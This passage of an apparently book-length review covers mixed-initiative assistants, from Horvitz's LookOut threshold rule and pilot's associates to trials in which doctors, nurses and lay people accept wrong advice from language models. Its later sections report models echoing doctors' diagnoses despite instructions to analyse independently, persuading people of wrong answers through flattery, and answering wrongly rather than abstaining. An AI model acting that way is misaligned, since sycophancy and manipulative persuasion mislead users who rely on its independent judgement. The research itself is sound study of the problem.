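A program that can take the lead needs a way to decide when to do so, just as an active critic must decide when to interrupt. Horvitz (1999) gave a mathematical rule for this decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and built it into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program.

When the user opened a message, LookOut used the words in it to estimate the probability that she would want her calendar. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If a colleague suggested lunch on Thursday, LookOut could open the calendar to Thursday and fill in an appointment for her to edit or discard.

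Whether it should do so depends on how good each possible outcome is for the user. Horvitz expressed this as a utility from 0 to 1. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Program's choice | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Leave out the option of asking for now, and let *p* be the probability that the user wants the calendar. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

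Acting = *p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal)

Not acting = *p* × u(no act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(no act, no goal)

Setting the two equal gives the threshold *p*\*, above which the program should act:

*p*\* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / {[u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)]}

The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action, here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The denominator adds the benefit of a wanted action, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, to that harm. The threshold is therefore 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the threshold would be 0.5.

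The threshold depends on the user's situation. A user absorbed in other work will find an unwanted calendar more annoying, and if the value of that outcome falls from 0.2 to 0, the threshold rises to about 0.63. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help. If the value of doing nothing when she wants the calendar falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.47.

Asking first is less intrusive than opening a calendar the user doesn't want, but slower than opening one she does. With the figures in the table, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 0.40, ask when it is between 0.40 and about 0.77, and open the calendar when it is higher. At 0.6, where it would previously have opened the calendar, it now asks.

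If the user is so busy that asking her a question has a utility of only 0.6 whatever she answers, the program should never ask. Even at the original threshold of 0.57, acting and doing nothing each have an expected utility of about 0.66.

The rule is sound if the numbers are right, but designers rarely know how much an interruption bothers a particular person. Horvitz let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Errors in the probability are a more serious problem. If LookOut's probabilities are accurate, users will want the calendar for about 80 percent of the messages it rates at 0.8, but a program that uses only the wording may misjudge unusual messages. The pump program's 0.75 had the same weakness.

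LookOut limited the damage from bad guesses. If it couldn't identify a day, it displayed the whole week. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew after a time that depended on how likely she was to want help. Horvitz also recorded how long several users spent on messages before opening the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages. He used these timings to set how long LookOut waited before offering help. He did not report whether people managed their appointments better with LookOut than without it.

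### Associates for pilots and satellite controllers

The US Pilot's Associate programme, set up in 1985, aimed to build an electronic crew member, even though a wrong guess by a computer in a cockpit can be dangerous. *From pilot's associate to satellite controller's associate* defines an associate as a system that monitors what the operator is doing and adapts its behaviour accordingly.

*The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) collects the papers from a 1994 workshop of pilots, designers and AI specialists. By then the US Army had a successor programme for helicopters, and Britain, France and Germany had similar projects. The aircrew at the workshop didn't want to become "tag along button pushers". They would accept an electronic crew member if it never surprised them and they always remained in charge.

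These conditions don't rule out mixed initiative, because taking the lead is different from having final authority. A human co-pilot may start a checklist or suggest another airport while the captain remains in command. But the condition about surprises is hard to meet, since a program that acts only in ways the pilot expects can't do much on its own. The NASA fault-management work raised a similar problem, in which a program switches to a backup pump without telling the controller.

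The workshop provides good evidence of what aircrew wanted, but not of how they performed with an associate. The software designers there reported that many parts of an electronic crew member existed but nobody had integrated them, and it was still uncertain whether the integrated system would run fast enough.

Christine Mitchell's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a computer associate. The task was based on a NASA control centre that allocates computers and communications equipment among satellites. Operators in the simulation monitored automatic equipment, replaced failed parts, and fitted in unscheduled requests for contact with a spacecraft.

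An associate has to infer what the operator is trying to do. The group's program, OFMspert, contained a model of the operator's job, divided into goals, plans, tasks and actions. When something happened in the simulation, the program determined which goals and tasks the operator ought to have. It then tried to match each of the operator's actions to one of them. Opening a page of data about a spacecraft's signal, for instance, might be part of checking a contact in progress.

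*Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) reports two tests of these inferences. One compared them with an expert's interpretation of the same actions, and the other with what operators said they were doing as they worked. The table shows how often the inferences matched for some of the 13 types of action.

| Operator's action | Match with the expert | Match with operators' own reports |
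|---|---|---|
| Configure equipment | 100% | 100% |
| Replace equipment | 75% | 95% |
| Reconfigure equipment | 91% | 61% |
| Open the equipment schedule | 22% | 90% |
| Open the events page | 18% | 54% |
| Open the page of pending items | 17% | 33% |

The program was mostly good at interpreting actions that changed the equipment, but often poor at explaining why an operator had opened a page, understandably, since people look at a page for many reasons and sometimes for none in particular. Suchman's photocopier had much the same difficulty with actions that fitted more than one plan. The results for the equipment schedule also show how much the assessment of the program depends on the standard used. If operators know best why they looked at the schedule, OFMspert's interpretations were more accurate than the expert's.

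ALLY was a version of OFMspert that could also control the equipment. In his doctoral research, James Bushman compared teams of one operator and ALLY with teams of two people. He measured how quickly they dealt with hardware failures, scheduling conflicts and three kinds of software failure, and how well they handled requests for support. The summary of *ALLY* reports that operators performed as well with the program as with a human associate, and in some cases better.

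This is a demanding comparison, because a human colleague can listen, notice mistakes and take over jobs without special programming. The result suggests that a program could do the second person's work on this task. But Bushman did not compare the team with an operator working alone or with ALLY running the centre alone, so we can't tell whether the pair was better than either. The failures were also of a few known types, so the study was unlikely to reveal any brittleness in ALLY. Two people might have found it easier to discuss a novel fault than an operator and ALLY would.

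ITSSO, another of the group's prototypes, was designed to train operators on the same simulation, but it was less successful. Mitchell reports that people who spent about five hours with it performed no better, and on some measures worse, than people who spent the same time experimenting freely with the simulation. She suspected that the trainees had needed more time, and that learning one task at a time had left them unprepared to handle several at once. The program worked and had a sensible rationale, and its designers learned that it didn't help only by comparing it with something simpler.

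### The case for tools the user controls

Some researchers thought it was a mistake to build programs that guess what people want. They preferred direct manipulation, in which the user operates objects on the screen, for example by dragging a file into a folder. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, the best-known advocate of direct manipulation, debated the question in print with Pattie Maes, who developed programs called software agents that act on the user's behalf.

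The main argument for direct manipulation is that it is predictable. The same action has the same result every time, so people learn what to expect and know who is responsible for a mistake. LookOut continued to learn from the user's behaviour, so it might open the calendar for one message and not for a similar one the next day, and the user would have trouble working out why. The aircrew who wanted no surprises had the same concern.

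Mitchell's group had some of the best evidence for this side. Before the work on ALLY, they used their model of the operator's job to design a better display, with moving icons for the equipment and windows showing the information needed for each task. Ten people used this display and ten used a keyboard interface. Operators with the new display detected that data had stopped flowing in an average of 57 seconds, compared with 312 seconds for those with the keyboard. They also caused fewer scheduling conflicts, 0.16 per session compared with 0.70. The operators kept complete control, and the improvement came from making the state of the system easier to see.

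Supporters of agents reply that direct control becomes impractical when there is too much to control. Maes had presented agents as a way to reduce work and information overload. A person planning an island's evacuation can drag one truck to one town, but arranging hundreds of trips this way would take too long. Direct manipulation also requires people to know what they want and which tool provides it, and the historian had never heard of the list-comparing program.

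Horvitz argued that designers should combine the two approaches. He agreed that nobody should build complicated reasoning to compensate for a bad interface, and he wanted automation only where it added real value beyond what users could do directly. LookOut therefore had an icon that users could click at any time, and a manual setting in which it acted only when they clicked. Even when it picked the wrong day, it left them near the right place in an ordinary calendar, where they could correct the date by hand.

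This answers much of the objection, because a wrong guess does little harm when the user can see it and undo it. It works less well for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, or that the user doesn't notice. The combination also doesn't make the program's timing more predictable. For a task as simple as opening a calendar, a good button might be enough.

### Planning with language-model agents

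Recent agents built on large language models can carry out long tasks on a computer, which makes unnoticed or irreversible actions more likely. Some designers have responded by sharing the planning between the user and the agent. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that first writes a list of steps and shows it in an editor. The user can change the plan before accepting it, and can still step in after the agent starts work.

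Suppose the technician uses such an agent to order a new cut-out. Its plan is to look up the part number, find the cheapest supplier and place the order. She knows that the cheapest supplier takes three weeks to deliver, so she adds a two-day delivery limit and a step in which she approves the order. TRAINS-95 similarly produced a complete plan for the user to criticise, but its users could discuss only railway routes.

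*Magentic-UI* presents the benefits of this design as hypotheses. Time spent on the plan may save time later and make success more likely, and the user may know more about the task than the agent or be better at planning it. The technician's knowledge of the supplier, for example, would help. On an unfamiliar task, though, she might approve a poor plan because it looks reasonable.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a more controlled test of how people should edit such plans. Each participant used two versions of a planning system in separate sessions. Both versions allowed general feedback and small direct edits. The full version, AMBIPOM, also let people comment on a particular part of the plan or change the plan's structure at a higher level. The researchers kept the two interfaces similar and compared efficiency, effort and success. Comparing two versions is a better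 way to find out which kinds of control are useful than testing a single prototype. The study also treats direct manipulation as part of working with an agent instead of an alternative to it. But people planned jointly with the model in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether joint planning is better than leaving the plan to the agent.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how 12 employees of a large technology company checked the finished work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent. They worked on three tasks at once, as a busy user might, and the researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes made errors. All 12 were familiar with agents but new to this one, so they may have checked its work differently from people with less technical knowledge or more practice using it.

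Some participants changed the task as they went along, so the researchers adjusted their criteria for a correct result and checked each outcome by hand. Allen and colleagues had argued that people discover their goals while planning, and a system that lets them do so is harder to score than one that answers a fixed question. For example, if the technician decides halfway through to borrow a cut-out from another pump, an agent that completes the original order has followed the plan but bought a part she no longer needs.

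## Whether the findings hold for language-model assistants

Checking an agent's finished work helps only if people can recognise its mistakes. The cognitive engineers doubted that people could do this reliably with expert systems, and their work implies four predictions about language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

- Wrong advice will leave people worse off than no advice.
- A person working with a strong model will do worse than the model alone.
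- People will do better if they commit themselves to an answer before seeing the model's.
- Explanations will do little to help people reject the model's errors.

Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 strongly support the prediction about wrong advice. On average, they also support the prediction about pairs, with some important exceptions. They have not yet shown a measurable benefit from committing to an answer first. Explanations affect people more than predicted, sometimes for the worse.

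### Wrong advice compared with no advice

To test whether wrong advice is worse than none, researchers need to know which advice is wrong and have some people work without advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did both. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the language model they used was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

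In one of the experiments, people without the model answered 28 percent of the questions correctly, and people who could consult it answered 10 percent correctly. Those with the model declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, compared with 17 percent for those without it, and their average confidence rating was 76 rather than 30. When people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with the model consulted it less often and their share of correct answers rose to 17 percent, but those without it got 33 percent right.

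Lehner and colleagues calculated in 1989 that a person could do well by consulting a program only when she thought she couldn't solve the problem herself. Marcoccia's participants mostly did need help, but the model's answers were no better than their own. The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions their model would get wrong. Some newer models they checked were often right on all but the hardest question.

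In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles, many of which have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants had a chatbot secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

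These two figures also show when the chatbot improves accuracy on average. If it is right in a share *q* of cases, the average change in accuracy is 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points, which is positive when *q* is above 0.375. A chatbot that was right only half the time would still raise average accuracy by 5 points, provided people responded to it in the same way. Like the joint-accuracy formula, this average does not account for how serious each error is.

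Telling people whether their answers are right seems to help them reject wrong advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which half of 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), these participants became far more likely to override wrong advice, though wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

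Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated feedback from payment. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. For some participants, the model had been wrong in every earlier conversation. It persuaded them 21 percent of the time if they had learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48 percent of the time if they had not. Without feedback, a model that had always been right was no more persuasive.

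A technician who follows bad advice about a pump finds out when the pump stops again, but a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never find out. Some users will therefore learn from experience to be careful with an assistant much sooner than others.

### Flawed advice to doctors and nurses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

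Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given the original ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The course clearly did not fully protect doctors from the model's errors. But both groups had the model's advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better with no advice.

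A study of nurses did include that comparison, although it did not use a language model. Woods, with his Ohio State colleagues Dane Morey and Mike Rayo, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review ten past intensive care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. In some cases they also saw an algorithm's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.

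Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report that the nurses distinguished emergencies from other patients 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. If, for example, nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other cases, a 100 percent decline would mean that nurses using AI rated both groups the same, and a 120 percent decline would mean that they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower.

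The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. This was in principle the kind of diverse pair that Woods had recommended in 1985, since each could have covered for the other. But the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, so they lost their advantage on those cases. The study is large and directly supports the old prediction, but most participants were students and Woods was testing a view he had held for 40 years. It is also closer to the alarm experiments than to a conversation with ChatGPT, because the nurses could not question the algorithm.

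### Pairs that score below the model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial of doctors using a language model. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources such as reference works. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors. In a later trial of treatment decisions, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

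Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the interface was part of the problem. They used the same cases and scoring as Goh's group, but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. The seventy doctors averaged 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent if they saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 82 percent if they saw it afterwards. The model alone averaged 87 percent, but its lead over the doctors who used it was too small to rule out chance.

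Doctors without AI scored almost the same in the two trials, and so did the model. This makes it plausible that the new design helped doctors benefit from the model. However, doctors were not randomly assigned to the old or new design. About a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one, so the later group may also have been better at using it.

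A third medical study shows where a doctor and a language model working together go wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered, saw the model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the model alone was right 87.5 percent of the time. The next table breaks down the 736 decisions.

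| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| Model wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors were right in 31 decisions where the model was wrong, but wrong in 67 where it was right. These figures are close to the invented ones for the pump technician in the joint-accuracy formula, who accepted 90 percent of right advice and rejected 30 percent of wrong advice. The doctors lost more by keeping their own wrong answers than they gained by resisting the model's, a pattern Meehl and Dawes would have recognised. A hospital could have raised average accuracy by telling the doctors to accept all the model's answers, but it would have lost those 31 correct decisions.

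Bean and colleagues (2026), in a study summarised in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, gave 1,298 lay people ten medical scenarios. Those who used one of three language models were no better than a control group at deciding what to do next, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. The models alone did well on the same task. Bean's group attributed the gap partly to incomplete exchanges of information and partly to people's difficulty in using the models' suggestions.

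If a person with a severe headache doesn't mention her stiff neck, a language model may give reasonable advice for the wrong illness. The model's accuracy on a complete written case is a poor guide to the quality of the advice she gets. Filtering the advice better would not help her much, because it fits everything she typed. Roth and colleagues saw a similar problem when technicians gave an expert system bad data.

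The evidence is similar across many kinds of task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

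The result hardly changed with generative AI. People using it outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Results also varied greatly between experiments. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as the mixed-initiative designers intended, but those experiments also differed from the rest in other ways.

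At least one study suggests that doctors can improve a strong model's diagnoses. In *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that language models diagnosed complex cases better after receiving input from physicians. The physicians advised the model, which did the final ranking. Their input was pooled, so the result does not show that one doctor would have helped as much.

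### Answering before seeing the advice

Hayes and colleagues had people work on the problem before seeing the program's suggestion, so that it would not influence them too early. The results were inconclusive. Everett's trial tested the same remedy with a language model. Doctors who answered first scored 3 points lower overall than doctors who saw the model's analysis first, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.6 points lower to 1.7 points higher. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient.

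The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The model's accuracy also matters, because being influenced early by a model that is usually right is mostly an advantage. Committing to an answer first ought to help when the model is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for those cases.

Everett and colleagues found an unexpected problem when doctors answered first. These doctors pasted their answers into the program along with the case, and the model seems to have used them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3 percent when the model did. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their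 users.

When a language model repeats a doctor's opinion back to her, she loses the benefit of an independent judgment and may take the agreement as confirmation. The early studies gave no reason to expect this, because an expert system applied the same rules whatever the user believed. A designer could avoid the problem by running the model on the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing her the result only after she has committed to that answer.

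People can also be persuaded by a model after committing to their own answer. Everyone in Jones's experiments answered before talking to the model, as did the dermatology doctors. Seventeen times, a doctor dropped a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the model. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the number might have been higher if the doctors had not answered first.

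A program can also show users alternatives to their first idea. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025), 14 teams, each with a doctor and a nurse, treated a simulated patient with a rare and dangerous reaction to the anaesthetic. Half the teams had a prototype aid. When they entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed its symptoms beside the six most likely alternatives.

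Teams with the aid took about as long to settle on the diagnosis as teams without it, an average of 545 seconds compared with 519. But they checked symptoms more systematically, and all of them ordered a blood test that some of the other teams skipped. Their nurses took a larger part in the discussion and reported a lower workload. In teams without the aid, doctors often decided early and then telephoned a senior colleague to justify the decision.

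A researcher in the next room updated the aid's display by hand, and no language model was involved. The teams also tended to suspect the right diagnosis from the start, so the simulation could not show whether the alternatives would have helped a team that started with a wrong one. Still, the simulation suggests that entering a diagnosis is more useful when the program responds with something to compare it with. AI Consult, the critic tested in Nairobi, works on a similar principle.

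### Explanations and citations

MYCIN's explanations did not help doctors judge whether a rule suited the patient, and newer explanations have not solved this problem. Some nurses in Morey's study saw notes highlighting data relevant to the patient's condition, and these data did not always support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the notes had very little influence once the prediction appeared as a solid red bar. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

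Explanations from language models can have a large effect on decisions, though not always a useful one. Chanda's group asked the dermatology doctors to judge whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 percent if they thought none did. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

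The result of 23 out of 25 is better than the old prediction would suggest. A citation gives the doctor something to check, and a source that doesn't support the answer is a good reason to reject the answer. The danger comes from wrong answers with sources that look convincing. Suppose the model recommends a cream and cites a guideline that does recommend it, but only for adults, and the patient is four. A doctor who checks only that the guideline mentions the cream may feel more confident than if she had seen no source.

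The researchers did not choose which answers would seem well supported, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to spot for other reasons too. To measure the citations' effect, an experimenter would have to show two groups of doctors the same wrong answers, with sources for one group and without them for the other.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when its output came with explanations. This need not contradict the nurse study, because explanations can raise average performance just by leading people to accept more advice from a model that is usually right. The experiments would need to report results separately for right and wrong advice to show whether explanations improve people's judgement or only make them more likely to accept advice.

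### What has changed since the expert systems

Language models cover a much broader range of subjects than expert systems did, which is one of the differences that could make the old studies irrelevant. The pump program had no rule about boxes in front of the motor. A language model has learned from text about airflow, deliveries and careless stacking, so if the technician mentions the boxes, it will probably explain why they matter. Much of the brittleness that McCarthy described came from lacking this kind of general knowledge.

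Breadth also makes the model's weaknesses harder to learn. Someone who used an expert system for pumps every week might notice that it did badly with electrical faults. Someone who asks the same assistant about pumps, tax and a child's rash has little reason to think its record on one subject applies to the next. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that AI "carries few markers of doubt" and rarely treats a subject as outside its area, unlike a human expert.

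Users can now also ask the questions and object to the answers, as the people who phoned for financial advice did. In Everett's trial, a doctor corrected the model more easily than any user could have corrected MYCIN. The model wrote that a patient had a fever, and the doctor replied that the case description didn't mention one. The model then wrote that 99.6°F is not technically a fever and revised its interpretation.

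But a program that accepts good objections may also accept bad ones, and it can use conversation to persuade. Jones's group found that talking with a language model changed people's minds much more often than a one-line hint giving the same answer. In another of their experiments, models persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In these experiments, negotiation often helped the adviser defend mistakes, although the cognitive engineers had hoped it would help people find them.

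An expert system prompted the user for the facts it needed, even if the prompts were annoying. With an assistant, the user usually has to decide what to mention, and Bean's participants often left out something important. An assistant can also prompt for missing facts, so a designer could restore some of the expert system's thoroughness without making the user answer a fixed list of questions.

The limits of a language model's knowledge are harder to see than an expert system's. MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response" when a doctor entered a bacterium it didn't cover. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort gave a wrong answer instead of holding back on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The figure excludes the questions it got right, so it is not the share of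 all its answers that were wrong.

The last difference is that the models are now better than many of their users. INTERNIST-1 found fewer diagnoses than the hospital doctors it was tested against. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of those cases. Stronger models have since replaced both o3 and the versions of GPT-4 used in most of the trials of doctors.

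A better model gives wrong advice less often, which reduces the total harm from the errors people accept. It is also harder for a person to improve on, as the joint-accuracy formula implies. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, a doctor who rejects even 3 percent of its right answers will probably make the pair less accurate than the model alone. As models improve, the prediction that a person and a model together will do worse than the model could therefore become more accurate but matter less to anyone who only wants to do better than a person alone.

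### Old lessons or old programs

The argument for applying the old findings to language-model assistants is that the user's task has changed less than the technology. Users still have to separate good advice from bad, and in the recent experiments people with very different training failed to do so, whether the advice came as a percentage, a paragraph or a conversation. The two large reviews also agree closely, although they cover almost entirely different studies and different kinds of AI. That agreement is hard to explain if the problem was only that earlier programs were weak.

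The other position is that the early researchers studied weak programs with rigid interfaces and mistook those faults for permanent ones. Much of Woods's argument concerned a machine that asked all the questions and could not discuss its answer, whereas a modern assistant lets the user ask questions and can discuss its answers. The doctors in Everett's study came close to the model's own score after a redesign that involved only new instructions, which suggests that a poor interface had held back the doctors in Goh's trial.

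Supporters of this view can also object that many recent experiments overestimate the danger. Qazi's group planted errors in cases that the model had not necessarily got wrong, and Marcoccia's group chose questions the model would fail. A strong model's natural mistakes probably fall more often on hard cases, which the user might have got wrong anyway. If a doctor working alone would have solved only 20 percent of those cases, following the model can lower her accuracy on them by at most 20 percentage points, whereas errors planted in cases she would have solved 80 percent of the time could lower it by as much as 80.

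This is a good objection to the size of the effects, but not to their existence. Morey's nurses made errors on real patients' cases that they handled easily without the algorithm, and the dermatology doctors gave up correct answers because of mistakes the model had made on its own. On present evidence, the difficulty of rejecting wrong advice carries over to language-model assistants. The complaints about machine-controlled questioning mostly do not, and how far the person and model together fall short of the model alone seems to depend a good deal on how designers combine the two.

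### The comparison that would decide

Most recent studies differ from the old ones in model, interface and users all at once. An experiment that could decide between the two positions would vary the model and the interface separately. It would randomly assign people to a strong current model or a much weaker one. With each model, half would use a fixed question-and-answer session ending in a recommendation, and half would have an open conversation. Another group would work without AI, and each model would also solve every case alone.

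All the groups would work on the same cases, and the models would make their own mistakes. The most important comparison would be between aided and unaided people on the cases where the aided person's model was wrong. The researchers would also compare each person-model pair's overall score with the model's score alone.

If weak programs and rigid interfaces caused the old results, people conversing with the strong model should reject most of its errors, or at least do no worse on those cases than people without AI. They should also match or beat the model overall. If the old results reflect a lasting difficulty with filtering advice, people will do worse than the unaided group on cases the model gets wrong, under both interfaces and however good the model is. Even if the results are mixed, a large difference between the interfaces with the same model would be evidence that conversation is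 worth including in the design.

The experiment would have to be large, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time gives only 100 wrong answers in 2,000 consultations. The Nairobi trial of AI Consult had too few bad alerts to settle the question. The experiment should also last for months and give some participants feedback on their decisions. Jones's results suggest that people could learn to distrust a bad adviser in a few conversations if someone told them when it was wrong, but nobody knows whether they could learn to recognise the occasional mistakes of a very good one.
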